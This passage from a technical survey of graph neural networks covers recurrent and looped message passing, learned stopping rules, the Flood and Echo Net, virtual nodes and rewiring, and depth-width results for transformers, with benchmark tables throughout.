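A network can also learn a good rule but lose accuracy in the arithmetic. Bianchi took the networks trained on the weighted-average task and, without changing their weights, ran them with 16-bit numbers instead of 64-bit ones. Stable-ChebNet's outputs changed by 18%, and its error more than quadrupled, rising by 0.077. Its R₉₀ stayed the same in 96% of cases, so checking R₉₀ alone would not have revealed the damage.

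A filter that Bianchi fitted to RingTransfer had large errors from both the fit and rounding. The ring had 40 nodes, on which waves can have 21 different frequencies, and copying a label 20 steps requires multiplying each wave by the right number between −1 and 1. The filter had 21 coefficients, enough to match all 21 numbers almost exactly. Rings of other sizes have frequencies in between, and the poor fit there gave a typical error of 6.6, even in high-precision arithmetic. With 32-bit numbers the error grew to about 52,000, because the filter adds large positive and negative terms that should nearly cancel, and rounding changes what is left.

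## Networks whose rounds grow with the graph

Pflueger, Tena Cucala and Kostylev, in *Recurrent Graph Neural Networks and Their Connections to Bisimulation and Logic*, point out that a network with a fixed number of rounds cannot express even a simple property such as reachability. One remedy is to choose the number of rounds separately for each graph. The rounds then can't all have their own weights, because a large graph would need rounds whose weights were never trained. So the network learns a single round and repeats it as often as the graph requires, which makes it recurrent.

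### One learned round, repeated

RecGNN, the design from *Learning Graph Algorithms With Recurrent Graph Neural Networks*, updates each node's state with

$$h_v^{(t+1)} = \text{GRU}\Big(h_v^{(t)},\ \sum_{u \in N(v)} \varphi\big(h_v^{(t)}, h_u^{(t)}\big)\Big)$$

Here φ is a small neural network that computes a message from the states at both ends of an edge. The GRU, a standard component of recurrent networks for text, has learned gates that control how much of the old state remains. RecGNN also uses skip connections, which carry earlier values directly to later rounds, and regularises the states during training.

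Mathys and colleagues ran RecGNN for 1.2n rounds on a graph of n nodes, which is 12 rounds on their ten-node training graphs, 120 on graphs of 100 nodes and 1,200 on graphs of 1,000. The diameter of a connected graph is at most n − 1, so 1.2n rounds are enough for every label to reach every node. They ran a second recurrent network, PGN, for the same number of rounds.

On prefix sums with 100 nodes, RecGNN labelled 93% of nodes correctly and got every node right on 66% of paths, with a standard deviation of 31 points between training runs. PGN labelled 52% of nodes correctly and got no complete path right. Under-reaching can't explain PGN's failure, because 120 rounds are more than the 99 the task needs.

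### When to stop

Running 1.2n rounds is wasteful on a graph with many nodes and a small diameter. It can also do harm, because a slightly inaccurate round may spoil an answer that was already correct. Extra rounds change nothing in the breadth-first procedure for distances, since nodes that have a value keep it, but a learned round doesn't automatically have this property. *Recurrent GNNs for algorithm learning* (Grötschla, Mathys and Wattenhofer, 2022), the published code for RecGNN, therefore includes separate tests for stabilisation and for extrapolation to larger graphs.

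The solution of many algorithms is an equilibrium, a state that another round would leave unchanged. *Deep Equilibrium Algorithmic Reasoning* (Georgiev, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) solves an equation for that state directly instead of counting rounds. If the solver evaluates the learned round repeatedly, distant labels don't arrive any sooner, because each evaluation still moves messages by one edge.

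A network can also learn when to stop. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Scale-Invariant Graph-related Problem Solving by Iterative Homogeneous Graph Neural Networks*, pool the states of all nodes after each round k and compute from them a confidence $c_k$ between 0 and 1. They treat this number as the probability of stopping at that point, so the probability of stopping exactly after round k is

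$$p_k = c_k \prod_{i=1}^{k-1} (1 - c_i)$$

Random stopping would make the network hard to train by gradient descent. Tang and colleagues' network instead outputs the average of the states from all rounds, weighted by the stopping probabilities $p_k$, and ends the computation once the probability of continuing is negligible. Suppose the confidence is 0 for nine rounds, then 0.9, then 0.95. The output is 0.9 times the state after round 10 plus 0.095 times the state after round 11, and the remaining probability of 0.005 is small enough to ignore. The training data does not need to specify when to stop.

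In practice the confidence is never exactly 0. With a confidence of 0.001 in every round, the network has only a 37% chance of still running after 1,000 rounds. Tang and colleagues add a mechanism that makes the confidence decay, so the network can run for much longer.

The training graphs had fewer than 34 nodes. The test graphs were lobster graphs, which are trees whose nodes all lie within two steps of a central path. The task was to find the length of the shortest path between two marked nodes. A network that learned when to stop had a success rate of 100% at every size up to 5,000 nodes. A similar network with 30 fixed layers had a success rate of 58% on graphs with 100 nodes and 1.6% on graphs with 5,000.

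The network scored 100% when it learned when to stop, but 92% when it repeated the same round a fixed number of times, equal to the largest graph size. The paper's tables disagree on whether the graphs had 500 or 1,000 nodes. Tang and colleagues suspect that errors built up in the unnecessary rounds. The learned number of rounds grew with the distance d between the marked nodes and stayed close to the minimum of d/2, the number of rounds that signals from both nodes need to meet in the middle.

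Pooling all the states makes this stopping rule more powerful than ordinary message passing. On a path, for example, the first node's bit could determine whether the network stops after one round or two. The last node could then compute the bit from the number of rounds, however long the path is. A rule like 1.2n can't transmit the bit this way, because it doesn't depend on the labels.

Without pooling, a node often can't detect when it has finished. In the path-finding example with legs of eight nodes, A1 and B1 have the same view for six rounds, although A1 is on the path and B1 isn't, so the network can't safely finalize either node's answer before round 7.

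### How the required depth grows

Wang, Luo and Wang (2026), in *Looped GNNs Beyond Fixed Depth*, call networks that repeat one learned round "looped" and classify tasks by the depth they require. They define a task's effective dependency radius as the smallest k for which the best possible prediction from a node's ball of radius k has a mean squared error of at most ε², averaged over random graphs and random nodes.

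| Class | How the radius grows | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Stays below a constant | A node's number of neighbours; the number of marked nodes within three steps |
| Growing below the diameter | Grows, but ever more slowly than D | On a ring of n nodes with random labels, the sum of all labels within √n steps |
| Diameter-scale | Grows in proportion to D | On the same ring, the sum of all labels; the distance to a marked source |

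The sums are scaled to have variance 1. A ring of 10,000 nodes has a diameter of 5,000, but the sum in the second row involves only the 201 labels within 100 steps. With ε² = 0.01, that sum's radius is 99.

This is an average-case measure, so it can differ greatly from a worst-case bound. Prefix sums modulo 2 and prefix OR both need n − 1 rounds in the worst case. For prefix sums modulo 2 on random bits, the best prediction at a node with a missing bit is ½, with a squared error of ¼. With ε² = 0.01, the radius must therefore cover 96% of the path, which puts the task in the diameter-scale class. For prefix OR, a radius of 5 is enough on paths of any length.

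A task defined by a long computation can also have a small radius. Suppose each node on a ring repeatedly replaces its state with 0.9 times the average of its two neighbours' states plus 0.1 times its own label, and the task is to predict the result after 1,000 rounds. Each round shrinks the influence of earlier states, so 22 rounds bring the mean squared error below 0.01 on a ring of any size.

Repeating a learned round also repeats its errors. Let e be the largest error in any one round, and suppose the correct update shrinks the difference between two states by at least a factor ρ. If the starting state is exact, Wang and colleagues show that the error after K rounds is at most

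$$e\,\frac{1-\rho^K}{1-\rho}$$

For ρ = 0.7, this bound stays below 3.4e however many rounds the network runs. The guarantee doesn't cover Bellman-Ford, because adding 1 to every estimate adds 1 to every result instead of shrinking the difference. With ρ = 1, the same calculation gives a bound of Ke, so after 1,000 rounds the bound is 1,000 times the error of one round. Rounding every number to 0 or 1 after each round, as in *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks*, prevents small errors from accumulating.

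Wang and colleagues tested looping on a task of repeated weighted averaging. They trained networks with two to eight rounds on graphs of 100 to 200 nodes and tested them on graphs of up to 20,000. In the hardest version, the number of averaging steps grew with the diameter, from 5 at 200 nodes to 50 at 20,000.

Networks trained only on the final answers did best when they ran for about as many rounds as in training, regardless of graph size, and further rounds increased the error. Networks trained on the correct partial result after every round benefited from more rounds on larger graphs, but in the hardest version the best number of rounds levelled off at about 2.5 times the number used in training. Each extra round added a small error, while its benefit kept shrinking.

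Training on partial results isn't always necessary, however. Tang and colleagues trained their networks only on final answers, and the networks still extrapolated to far longer distances. Each layer resembles a step of Bellman-Ford, which probably made the right rule easier to learn.

Wang and colleagues don't solve the stopping problem. For each graph size, they tried several numbers of rounds on two graphs with known answers and kept the number that worked best, so their method requires solved examples as large as the graphs of interest. They also applied looping to chip placement, where a network predicts the position of every cell in a circuit. On synthetic circuits of 2,400 to 2,800 cells, running the network's main block twice instead of once reduced the error from 7.54 to 5.30, after both versions had trained further on medium-sized circuits. On real circuits, the error fell from 6.78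 to 6.01. The block ran twice at every size, so these results are evidence for extra depth but not for depth that grows with the graph.

### A wave out and back

In the recurrent networks above, every node sends messages in every round, even if it has nothing new to send. The Flood and Echo Net of Mathys and colleagues activates nodes only when a wave reaches them:

1. Choose one node as the origin and group all nodes by their distance from it.
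2. In the flood, the nodes at distance 1 update from the origin, then those at distance 2 update from those at distance 1, and so on outwards. After each group's update, neighbours within the group also exchange messages.
3. In the echo, the order reverses. Starting with the farthest group, neighbours within the group exchange messages, and then the nodes one step closer to the origin update from them.

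A phase consists of one flood and one echo. Within a phase, the flood uses the same learned functions at every distance, as does the echo, so the network can run on graphs of any size without needing a depth chosen for each one.

On a path, a single flood from v1 can carry out the prefix-sum procedure. On six nodes, this takes five steps and five messages. An ordinary network also needs five rounds, but it sends messages both ways along all five edges in each round, for a total of 50 messages.

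### Fewer messages but as many steps

A phase is not comparable to a round because it can take many steps. Messages cross one edge per step, so a flood takes as many steps as the distance from its origin to the farthest node, and a full phase takes up to about 2D steps. The locality limit applies to these steps as it does to rounds. On a path, the flood takes exactly the n − 1 steps that prefix sums require.

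The design reduces the number of messages. In a graph with m edges, each phase uses at most four messages per edge, or O(m) in total. If every node sends in every round, a network needs on the order of Dm messages. For prefix sums, distances and path finding, D can be proportional to n, so the total can be on the order of nm. On a path of 1,000 nodes, RecGNN sends about 2.4 million messages in 1,200 rounds, while the Flood and Echo Net sends about 4,000 in two phases.

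An ordinary message-passing algorithm could also send fewer messages. In the breadth-first procedure, for example, a node needs to send its value only once, in the round after receiving it. The difference between O(m) and O(nm) therefore depends on comparing the Flood and Echo Net with networks whose nodes send messages in every round.

Sending fewer messages didn't make the network faster either. On paths of 100 nodes, it sent about 60 times fewer messages than RecGNN but took 0.42 milliseconds per graph, while RecGNN took 0.07. Its two phases take about 4n steps on a path, compared with 1.2n for RecGNN, and the program must first compute the distances from the origin. Mathys and colleagues note that a path is the worst case for this comparison, and that a better implementation could exploit the small number of nodes active at a time.

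### From 10 nodes to 1,000

Mathys and colleagues trained all the networks on graphs of ten nodes. They ran the Flood and Echo Net for two phases, starting either from a marked node (fixed origin) or from a random one. The table gives graph accuracy. The values for distances and path finding again come from the paper's appendix.

| Network | Prefix sums, 100 nodes | Distance, 100 | Distance, 1,000 | Path finding, 100 | Path finding, 1,000 |
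|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGN | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| RecGNN | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Flood and Echo, random origin | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Flood and Echo, fixed origin | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

With a fixed origin, the Flood and Echo Net did best on every task, but much of this advantage comes from the choice of origin. In the distance task the origin is the marked source, so grouping the nodes by distance already performs the breadth-first search, and the network only has to learn to alternate between "even" and "odd" as the wave passes. With a random origin, it did worse than RecGNN on both distances and path finding.

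The shape of the graph may explain why a random origin hurts performance most in the distance task. In a tree, the route between any two nodes first leads towards the origin and then away from it, so the first echo and the second flood can carry a message along the whole route. In a graph with rings, a shortest path can lead towards and away from the origin several times, so a breadth-first search that follows the waves may need more than two phases.

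### The best possible score from a random origin

With a single phase and a random origin, some nodes cannot compute their prefix sums, even on a path. If the wave starts at $v_j$, the echo carries the sum from $v_1$ back to $v_j$, so $v_1$ to $v_j$ can all be right. But the flood to the nodes beyond $v_j$ left before that sum arrived, and the echo on their side brings them only bits from further along. These $n - j$ nodes can only guess, unless $j = 1$, in which case the flood gives every node what it needs.

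Averaging over all possible origins gives the highest possible node accuracy:

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left(n + \sum_{j=2}^{n} \frac{n+j}{2}\right)$$

For ten nodes this is 82.00%, and the trained network reached 81.69%. More origins raise the ceiling, because only the one farthest from v1 limits how many nodes can be right. With five random origins, the network reached 93.90% on ten nodes, where the ceiling is 96.91%, and 91.86% on 100 nodes, where the ceiling is 92.39%. So it used nearly all the information the waves delivered, although it fell three points short on ten nodes with five origins.

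### Harder algorithms

Prefix sums need only a simple update at each node. *SALSA-CLRS* (2023) is a benchmark of six more demanding graph algorithms. It keeps the edges of the input graph, unlike the earlier CLRS benchmark, which connects every pair of nodes so that each is one step from every other.

Mathys and colleagues trained on graphs of at most 16 nodes and ran the Flood and Echo Net for one phase. The other networks received the number of steps the algorithm takes, so they needed no stopping rule. The table gives node accuracy on random graphs.

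| Task | Flood and Echo, 16 nodes | Flood and Echo, 1,600 | PGN, 1,600 | RecGNN, 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 100% | 99.6% | 98.9% | 99.2% |
| Eccentricity (distance to the farthest node) | 99.8% | 81.5% | 64.6% | 63.0% |
| Maximal independent set | 91.5% | 87.4% | 98.9% | 88.2% |
| Dijkstra's shortest paths | 98.3% | 59.6% | 92.2% | 60.6% |
| Minimum spanning tree | 87.2% | 48.9% | 71.9% | 56.0% |
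| Depth-first search | 69.5% | 26.2% | 25.8% | 16.8% |

PGN failed on all three simpler tasks but did far better than the other two networks on Dijkstra's algorithm. Which network generalises seems to depend on how well its update fits the algorithm.

One phase was too little computation for some of these tasks. When Mathys and colleagues ran as many phases as the algorithm has steps, accuracy at finding a maximal independent set (one to which no further node can be added) rose from 87.4% to 99.2% on graphs with 1,600 nodes. Extra phases also improved the results for Dijkstra's algorithm.

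Depth-first search is hard for a different reason. It follows one branch as far as possible, then returns to the last node with an unexplored neighbour, so it visits nodes one at a time even when the diameter is small. PGN and RecGNN ran for the algorithm's full length and still got most nodes wrong. Jürß, in *Recursive Algorithmic Reasoning*, attributes such failures to a lack of memory for storing and returning to earlier states. Adding a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first, considerably improved generalisation to larger graphs.

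Small errors add up even in breadth-first search, the task best suited to a wave spreading from the source. On random graphs with 1,600 nodes, where distances are short, the Flood and Echo Net got 99.6% of nodes right but only 6% of graphs completely right. On graphs that join points in the plane into triangles, where distances are longer, node accuracy fell to 50% at 1,600 nodes and no graph was completely right. The wave reaches every node in both kinds of graph, so the errors must come from the learned updates.

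## Virtual nodes, added edges and global attention

Running more rounds lets a node receive information from farther away. Adding edges or nodes to the graph before message passing starts can do the same. Messages still move one edge per round, but the added edges shorten the distances between nodes.

### A binary tree over a path

Prefix sums show how much there is to gain. Place a balanced binary tree over the path, so that the path's nodes are its leaves, and label the edges so that every tree node can tell its left child from its right. The network then computes in two sweeps:

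1. Upwards, each tree node adds its two children's sums modulo 2.
2. Downwards, each tree node receives the sum of all bits to the left of its own stretch of the path. It passes this number to its left child unchanged. For its right child, it first adds the left child's sum. The root starts with 0.

Each leaf finally adds its own bit to the number it receives. In this example with eight nodes, each column shows the values at the tree nodes above that leaf:

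| | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 | v7 | v8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| round 1: sum of two | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| round 2: sum of four | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| round 3: sum at the root | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| round 4: number from the root | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| round 5: one level down | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
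| round 6: at the leaf | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The saving here is only one round, six instead of seven, but it grows with the length of the path. Each doubling of the path adds only two rounds, so a path of 1,024 nodes takes 20 rounds instead of 1,023. One-bit messages are enough, because a single bit summarises a stretch of any length.

### Reversing the bits

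Now suppose the 1,024 nodes must reverse their bits, so that v1 outputs the bit of v1024, v2 that of v1023, and so on. No summary will do here, because the right half of the path needs all 512 bits from the left half. Only two edges lead into the right half and the part of the tree above it: one from the root, and the path's own middle edge. If a message carries B bits, the number of rounds is at least

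$$\frac{512}{2B} = \frac{256}{B}$$

With one-bit messages, the bound is 256 rounds on a graph of diameter 20. With 32-bit messages, it drops to 8, so distance is again the stricter limit. But on a path of about a million nodes ($2^{20}$), where the diameter is only 40, a network needs at least 128 rounds even with states of 64 32-bit numbers.

Adding an edge between each node and its mirror image would let the network solve the reversal in one round. But prefix sums on that graph would still take at least 512 rounds, so which shortcuts help depends on the task.

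### One node joined to all others

The most common shortcut is a virtual node, an extra node joined to every node of the graph. In the usual update rule, given in *Understanding Virtual Nodes* (Southern, Di Giovanni and colleagues, 2024), the virtual node updates from all nodes in each round, and every ordinary node updates from its neighbours and the virtual node's previous state. This adds only one edge per node and lets any label reach any node in two rounds.

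Southern and colleagues also derive exactly how a virtual node changes the commute time between two nodes. On a path of 1,024 nodes, adding a virtual node cuts the commute time between the ends from about 2.1 million steps to about 5,060. On a graph where all n nodes are already joined to each other, the commute time rises slightly, from 2(n − 1) to 2n.

But commute time doesn't measure how much information the virtual node can carry. In the reversal task, the right half of the path receives one message per round from the virtual node and one across the middle edge, so the bound is 256/B again.

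A virtual node can even be slower than the tree at prefix sums, because it sends the same message to everyone. Suppose the network runs L rounds. Choose nodes 2L + 2 steps apart, and halfway between them choose bits that are more than L steps from any chosen node along the path. These hidden bits can affect the chosen nodes' answers only through the virtual node, which has sent at most (L − 1)B bits about them. There are about n/(2L + 2) hidden bits, and each combination requires different answers, so

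$$2B(L^2 - 1) \ge n$$

up to rounding. For $2^{20}$ nodes and 32-bit messages, the network needs at least 128 rounds, compared with 40 on the tree.

A virtual node that averages the states it receives also cannot give more weight to the one distant node that matters. Southern and colleagues prove that after two rounds with such a virtual node, all nodes more than two steps from a given node have the same influence on it.

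Mishayev and colleagues tested a virtual node on their Two-Radius task, where it acts much like the existing central node. The virtual node helped a GCN at some graph sizes, but the GCN still failed on the larger graphs. With 100 sources, using 5, 10 or 20 identical central nodes gave worse results than using one.

### Memories with rows, and virtual nodes on demand

One remedy is Marcoccia's memory with separate rows. Each source's key determines which row it writes to, and each target's key determines which row it reads. This makes the stored information easier to find, but capacity is still limited because the counting bound applies to all the rows together.

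In the tree lookup with 16 leaves, the networks with pooled virtual nodes got 74% to 75% right, and the network with addressable rows got 100%. With 64 leaves, the pooled networks got 5% to 6% and the network with rows got 26%. The network with rows had about 37,500 weights, while the pooled networks had 363,000 and 2.3 million, so a lack of weights doesn't explain the pooled networks' lower scores.

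A test on Two-Radius isolates the effect of addressing more directly. Marcoccia kept the memory at 192 numbers and the network at 3,850 weights in both conditions. Accuracy reached 100% within 500 training updates with addressed writing and reading, but was 59% after 5,000 updates when every row received the same summary.

*Learn When and Where to Connect* (Lee and Whang, 2026) introduces MAVN, a method that learns where to add virtual nodes. At each layer, MAVN selects any number of virtual nodes from a pool and connects each to a subset of the graph's nodes. The selection depends on the nodes' current states, so different layers can use different shortcuts. On nine real-world datasets, MAVN improved on the underlying networks without virtual nodes by up to 46.5%. Lee and Whang also prove that, with suitable weights, MAVN can produce any desired pattern of connections, but they don't prove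 that training finds a useful one.

### Many routes at once

The tree and the virtual node both force long-range messages through a single node. An expander graph avoids this bottleneck because any division of the graph into two large parts cuts many edges, even though each node has few neighbours.

The hypercube has a similar property and is easy to work through by hand. Its 1,024 nodes are numbered from 0 to 1,023 in binary, and two nodes are joined if their numbers differ in exactly one of the ten digits. Reversing the path means sending the bit of node i to node 1,023 − i, whose digits are all flipped. In round k, every node swaps the bit it holds with the neighbour that differs in the k-th digit, so every bit arrives after ten rounds. With eight nodes, for example, the bit of node 000 travels through 100 and 110 to 111.

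Prefix sums also take ten rounds if neighbours swap the totals of ever larger blocks. The table compares the four graphs when each message carries one bit:

| Graph | Edges | Diameter | Rounds for prefix sums | Rounds for reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| Path with binary tree | 3,069 | 20 | 20 | at least 256 |
| Path with virtual node | 2,047 | 2 | at least 23 | at least 256 |
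| Hypercube | 5,120 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The virtual node gives the smallest diameter but not the fewest rounds.

A network can use such a graph alongside the original one. *Schreier-Coset Graph Rewiring* (2026) joins each node to a counterpart in a second, well-connected graph by an edge of resistance 1/ε. The effective resistance between two nodes is then at most the resistance between their counterparts plus 2/ε. If the second graph is the hypercube and ε is 1, the resistance between the two ends of the path falls from 1,023 to at most 2.23.

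### Choosing edges by measuring the graph

Rewiring methods add edges where a measurement indicates a bottleneck, and some also remove edges elsewhere. Three measures are common:

- **Curvature.** A typical method, as Attali and colleagues describe it, removes edges with very positive curvature and adds as few edges as possible to relieve those with very negative curvature.
- **Spectral gap.** This is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, the matrix with each node's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for each edge. It is 0 if the graph is disconnected and small if only a few edges hold large parts together.
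- **Effective resistance.** Miquel-Oliver and colleagues repeatedly add an edge between the two nodes with the highest resistance and remove the edge with the lowest, unless removing it would disconnect the graph.

In the graph of two triangles joined by a bridge from a3 to b3, adding an edge from a1 to b1 improves all three measures. The curvature of the bridge rises from −0.67 to 0, the spectral gap rises from 0.44 to 1, and the resistance between a1 and b1 falls from 2.33 to 0.70. The triangles can also exchange twice as many bits per round.

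Better connections don't always improve predictions. Miquel-Oliver and colleagues tested their method on two citation graphs and two graphs of university web pages. They report that it carried distant signals better but could also make the nodes' states more alike in deep networks. Combining it with PairNorm, which keeps the states apart, improved the results, especially where neighbours tend to have different labels. Kormann and colleagues got similarly mixed results with three other rewiring methods.

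Measuring the graph can also take a lot of computation. The resistance-based method recalculates the resistance between all pairs of nodes after each edit. *NearFormer* (Parviz, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) uses less computation by choosing edges based on similarity. It connects each node to a few nodes picked at random from roughly the 100 most similar to it. Similarity depends on labels or on eigenvectors of the Laplacian. The paper's formula gives two picks per node for graphs of up to about 190 million nodes.

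Parviz and colleagues prove that the added edges never increase the distance or resistance between two nodes. They caution that a trained network may still give an added edge almost no weight. On graphs of about 100 nodes or fewer, nearly every node counts as similar, so the choice of which edges to add is close to random.

### Attention between all pairs

A transformer adds every possible edge. In each layer, every node computes a score for every other node and averages their states, weighted by these scores. Unlike a virtual node, attention can give each receiver a different message. If each node's state includes its position, one layer can reverse the path by having each node put nearly all its weight on the node at the mirrored position. For 1,024 nodes, each layer computes about a million scores.

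Even with all pairs connected, some tasks need several layers. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied a model that must decide for every pair of nodes whether a path joins them. They prove that L layers can do this on every graph of diameter up to $3^L$. (If the graph is disconnected, its diameter here is the largest distance within any connected part.)

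Each attention layer triples the distance that a node's list covers. Suppose each node's state lists all nodes within r steps. Two nodes have a positive score if their lists overlap, which means they are at most 2r steps apart. Each node then adds the lists of all nodes with which it has a positive score. Those lists extend another r steps, so the new list covers 3r steps. Since every node starts with a list of its direct neighbours, r is 1, then 3, then 9. Seven layers are enough for the path of 1,024 nodes, because $3^7$ is 2,187.

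These results concern a simplified model, the "disentangled" transformer:

- Each node starts with its full row of the adjacency matrix, so the input to each node grows with the graph.
- Each layer appends its result to the state instead of adding it. After seven layers on 1,024 nodes, a state holds 262,144 numbers.
- The scores pass through a ReLU instead of the usual softmax.
- The proof that no model can go beyond $3^L$ assumes that no weight is negative.

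The limit also appeared when Ye and colleagues trained models without restricting the weights. Two-layer models were at least 99% accurate only for connected pairs up to 9 steps apart, and three-layer models only up to 27. A standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9 steps.

### What the training data selected

Models that could represent the right method didn't always learn it. Ye and colleagues trained standard two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 nodes. The models got almost every new graph of the same kind entirely right, but almost none of the graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, even though no two connected nodes in those graphs were more than 9 edges apart.

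The models had partly learned the shortcut of treating two nodes as connected if both had many neighbours. This works on most random graphs but fails when a graph contains two separate groups of well-connected nodes. Ye and colleagues show that, under symmetry assumptions, the weights split into a part that follows paths and a part that uses these neighbour counts.

Whether the transformer relies more on following paths or on the shortcut depends on the training graphs. Following paths can't identify two connected nodes as connected if they are more than $3^L$ steps apart, so training on such pairs strengthens the shortcut. Training on disconnected graphs weakens it, because it predicts connections between nodes that have no path between them. When Ye and colleagues removed all training graphs of diameter above 9, the two-layer transformer learned to handle the two chains.

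Training only on very easy graphs didn't work either. A one-layer model, which has a diameter limit of 3, did best when trained on graphs with diameters up to 3. It failed on longer chains when the training maximum was 2, and struggled to learn the path-following method when the maximum was 4.

### Trading depth for width

Ye and colleagues' states grow with the number of nodes, but logarithmic depth is also possible with much smaller states. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove that a transformer can find a graph's connected components with on the order of log D layers and width $N^\varepsilon$, for any fixed ε above 0, where N is the length of the input edge list. By contrast, Loukas's bound for checking a marked subgraph means that message passing at constant width needs a depth that grows as a power of the graph's size.

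The proof turns a known parallel algorithm into a transformer. The algorithm runs on many machines that each have little memory and can send messages to any other. One transformer layer can simulate one round of their communication. Sanford and colleagues also show that about log D layers are necessary at limited width if a well-known conjecture holds. The conjecture is that such machines need on the order of log n rounds to tell one ring of n nodes from two rings of n/2.

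In an experiment on sequences of 100 symbols, they trained transformers to follow a chain of k references from one position to another. Four layers handled chains of up to 4 references, five layers up to 8, and six layers up to 16. Each added layer doubled the maximum length, in line with their theoretical construction. They also prove that several forms of attention designed to use less computation need either k layers or almost as much computation as full attention.

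The width a shallow transformer needs depends on the task. Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms*, show that logarithmic depth also suffices for shortest paths, but their construction needs a width slightly above √N. They also compared trained models on connectivity, where the transformer's longer reach helped only with more training data. With 1,000 training graphs, a transformer with 60 million weights scored 92.9% and a message-passing network 94.0%. With 100,000, the transformer reached 98.0% and the message-passing network 94.4%.

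In *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks*, Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues (2025) prove that two layers can distinguish one ring from two, however large the graph is, if the width grows in proportion to n. The model gathers all n edges in a single state, and the update function then solves the task by itself. As with an unrestricted readout, this computation doesn't add to the number of layers.

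They also prove that, for some tasks, a narrower model needs more layers. Suppose the edges are directed, each node starts with its row of the adjacency matrix, and the model must detect whether any two nodes have edges to each other. Then the product of width, bits per number, attention heads and layers must grow at least in proportion to n. This bound doesn't rely on the conjecture about rings. If every node has at most d neighbours, however, one layer with a width of about d log n is enough.

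Constants can matter as much as growth rates. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a transformer with d layers can decide whether a path joins two given nodes in any graph with up to $2^{(d-20)/2}$ nodes, so 40 layers are enough for 1,024 nodes. For a graph with n nodes, the construction also adds n³ blank tokens to the input as working space, which is about a billion tokens for the 1,024-node graph.

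### Features computed beforehand

Rewiring and transformers often rely on positional encodings, numbers that describe each node's place in the graph. Computing these numbers can itself require information from the whole graph. For example, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian is 0.27 for the ring of 12 nodes and 0 for the two rings of 6. If a program writes this eigenvalue into every node's label, even an anonymous network can tell the two graphs apart without any rounds of message passing.

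The program that calculated the eigenvalue had access to all the edges, so the limit still holds for message passing but not for the system as a whole. Comparing networks only by their number of rounds is therefore unfair if just one of them receives such features. The same is true of edges chosen by effective resistance or by eigenvectors.

Encodings computed from the edges alone can't replace every message. In the prefix-sum task, for example, they contain no information about the bits, but a feature computed from the labels can. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) gives the example of an edge feature that depends on the sum of all nodes' starting states. This feature gives the nodes at both ends of its edge information from the whole graph before the first round.

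## How far away the needed information lies in real data

The lower bounds on rounds matter only when the right answer depends on distant nodes. The prefix-sum task is designed so that it always does, but in real data nobody knows in advance how far away the needed information lies. Researchers therefore vary the number of rounds, or hide the distant part of the graph, and check whether predictions get worse.

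Kormann and colleagues argue that practical tasks seldom need long range, provided that the designer has built the graph sensibly.

### Accuracy with 2 rounds and with 64

The main evidence comes from classifying nodes in seven common datasets with networks of different depths. An ordinary GCN did best with two rounds on all seven, but deep GCNs are hard to train. GCNII is a better test because it mixes each node's initial state back in at every round, which keeps it working at greater depths. The table gives its accuracy.

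| Dataset | 2 rounds | 4 | 8 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (citations) | 76.3% | 75.3% | 75.7% | 76.3% |
| CiteSeer (citations) | 76.0% | 76.4% | 76.6% | 77.6% |
| PubMed (citations) | 88.3% | 88.2% | 88.4% | 88.6% |
| OGBN (citations) | 58.2% | 58.5% | 56.4% | 56.2% |
| Photo (products bought together) | 86.9% | 86.5% | 85.5% | 85.1% |
| Computers (products bought together) | 81.5% | 81.3% | 81.2% | 81.2% |
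| Roman-Empire (words in a text) | 56.9% | 65.1% | 61.0% | 58.0% |

On six of the seven datasets, no number of rounds up to 64 improved on two rounds by more than 1.6 points. On the seventh, Roman-Empire, four rounds were clearly better than two, but further rounds lowered the accuracy.

Kormann and colleagues also suspect that deep GCNs get worse because the extra rounds mostly bring in labels unrelated to the answer. The usual explanation is over-smoothing, in which the nodes' states become alike, but on Photo and Roman-Empire the accuracy fell before that happened.

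A flat row in the table shows only that extra rounds didn't help this network, though. The network may have failed to use information within its reach, as many did when Bianchi asked them to copy a label along a path. The datasets are also popular benchmarks for networks with few rounds, not a representative sample of practical tasks. Kormann and colleagues call for statistics that would measure how far away a task's relevant information lies. Until someone applies such statistics widely, "seldom" is only a plausible guess.

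### Why distant evidence fades in sparse communities

The value of each further round can be calculated for one kind of random graph. In *The Value of Depth in Message Passing on Sparse Graphs*, Baranwal (2026) studies graphs with two communities, where nodes are more likely to share an edge if they belong to the same community. Each node also has a label that gives a noisy hint about its community. The task is to infer each node's community from its own label and the labels of the nodes around it.

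Nodes in the graph have Δ neighbours on average, and each neighbour belongs to the node's own community with probability (1 + γ)/2, so a higher γ means that edges favour the same community more. With Δ = 3 and γ = 0.467, a neighbour shares the node's community 73% of the time, but a node four steps away does so only 52% of the time, because the excess over 50% is multiplied by γ at each step.

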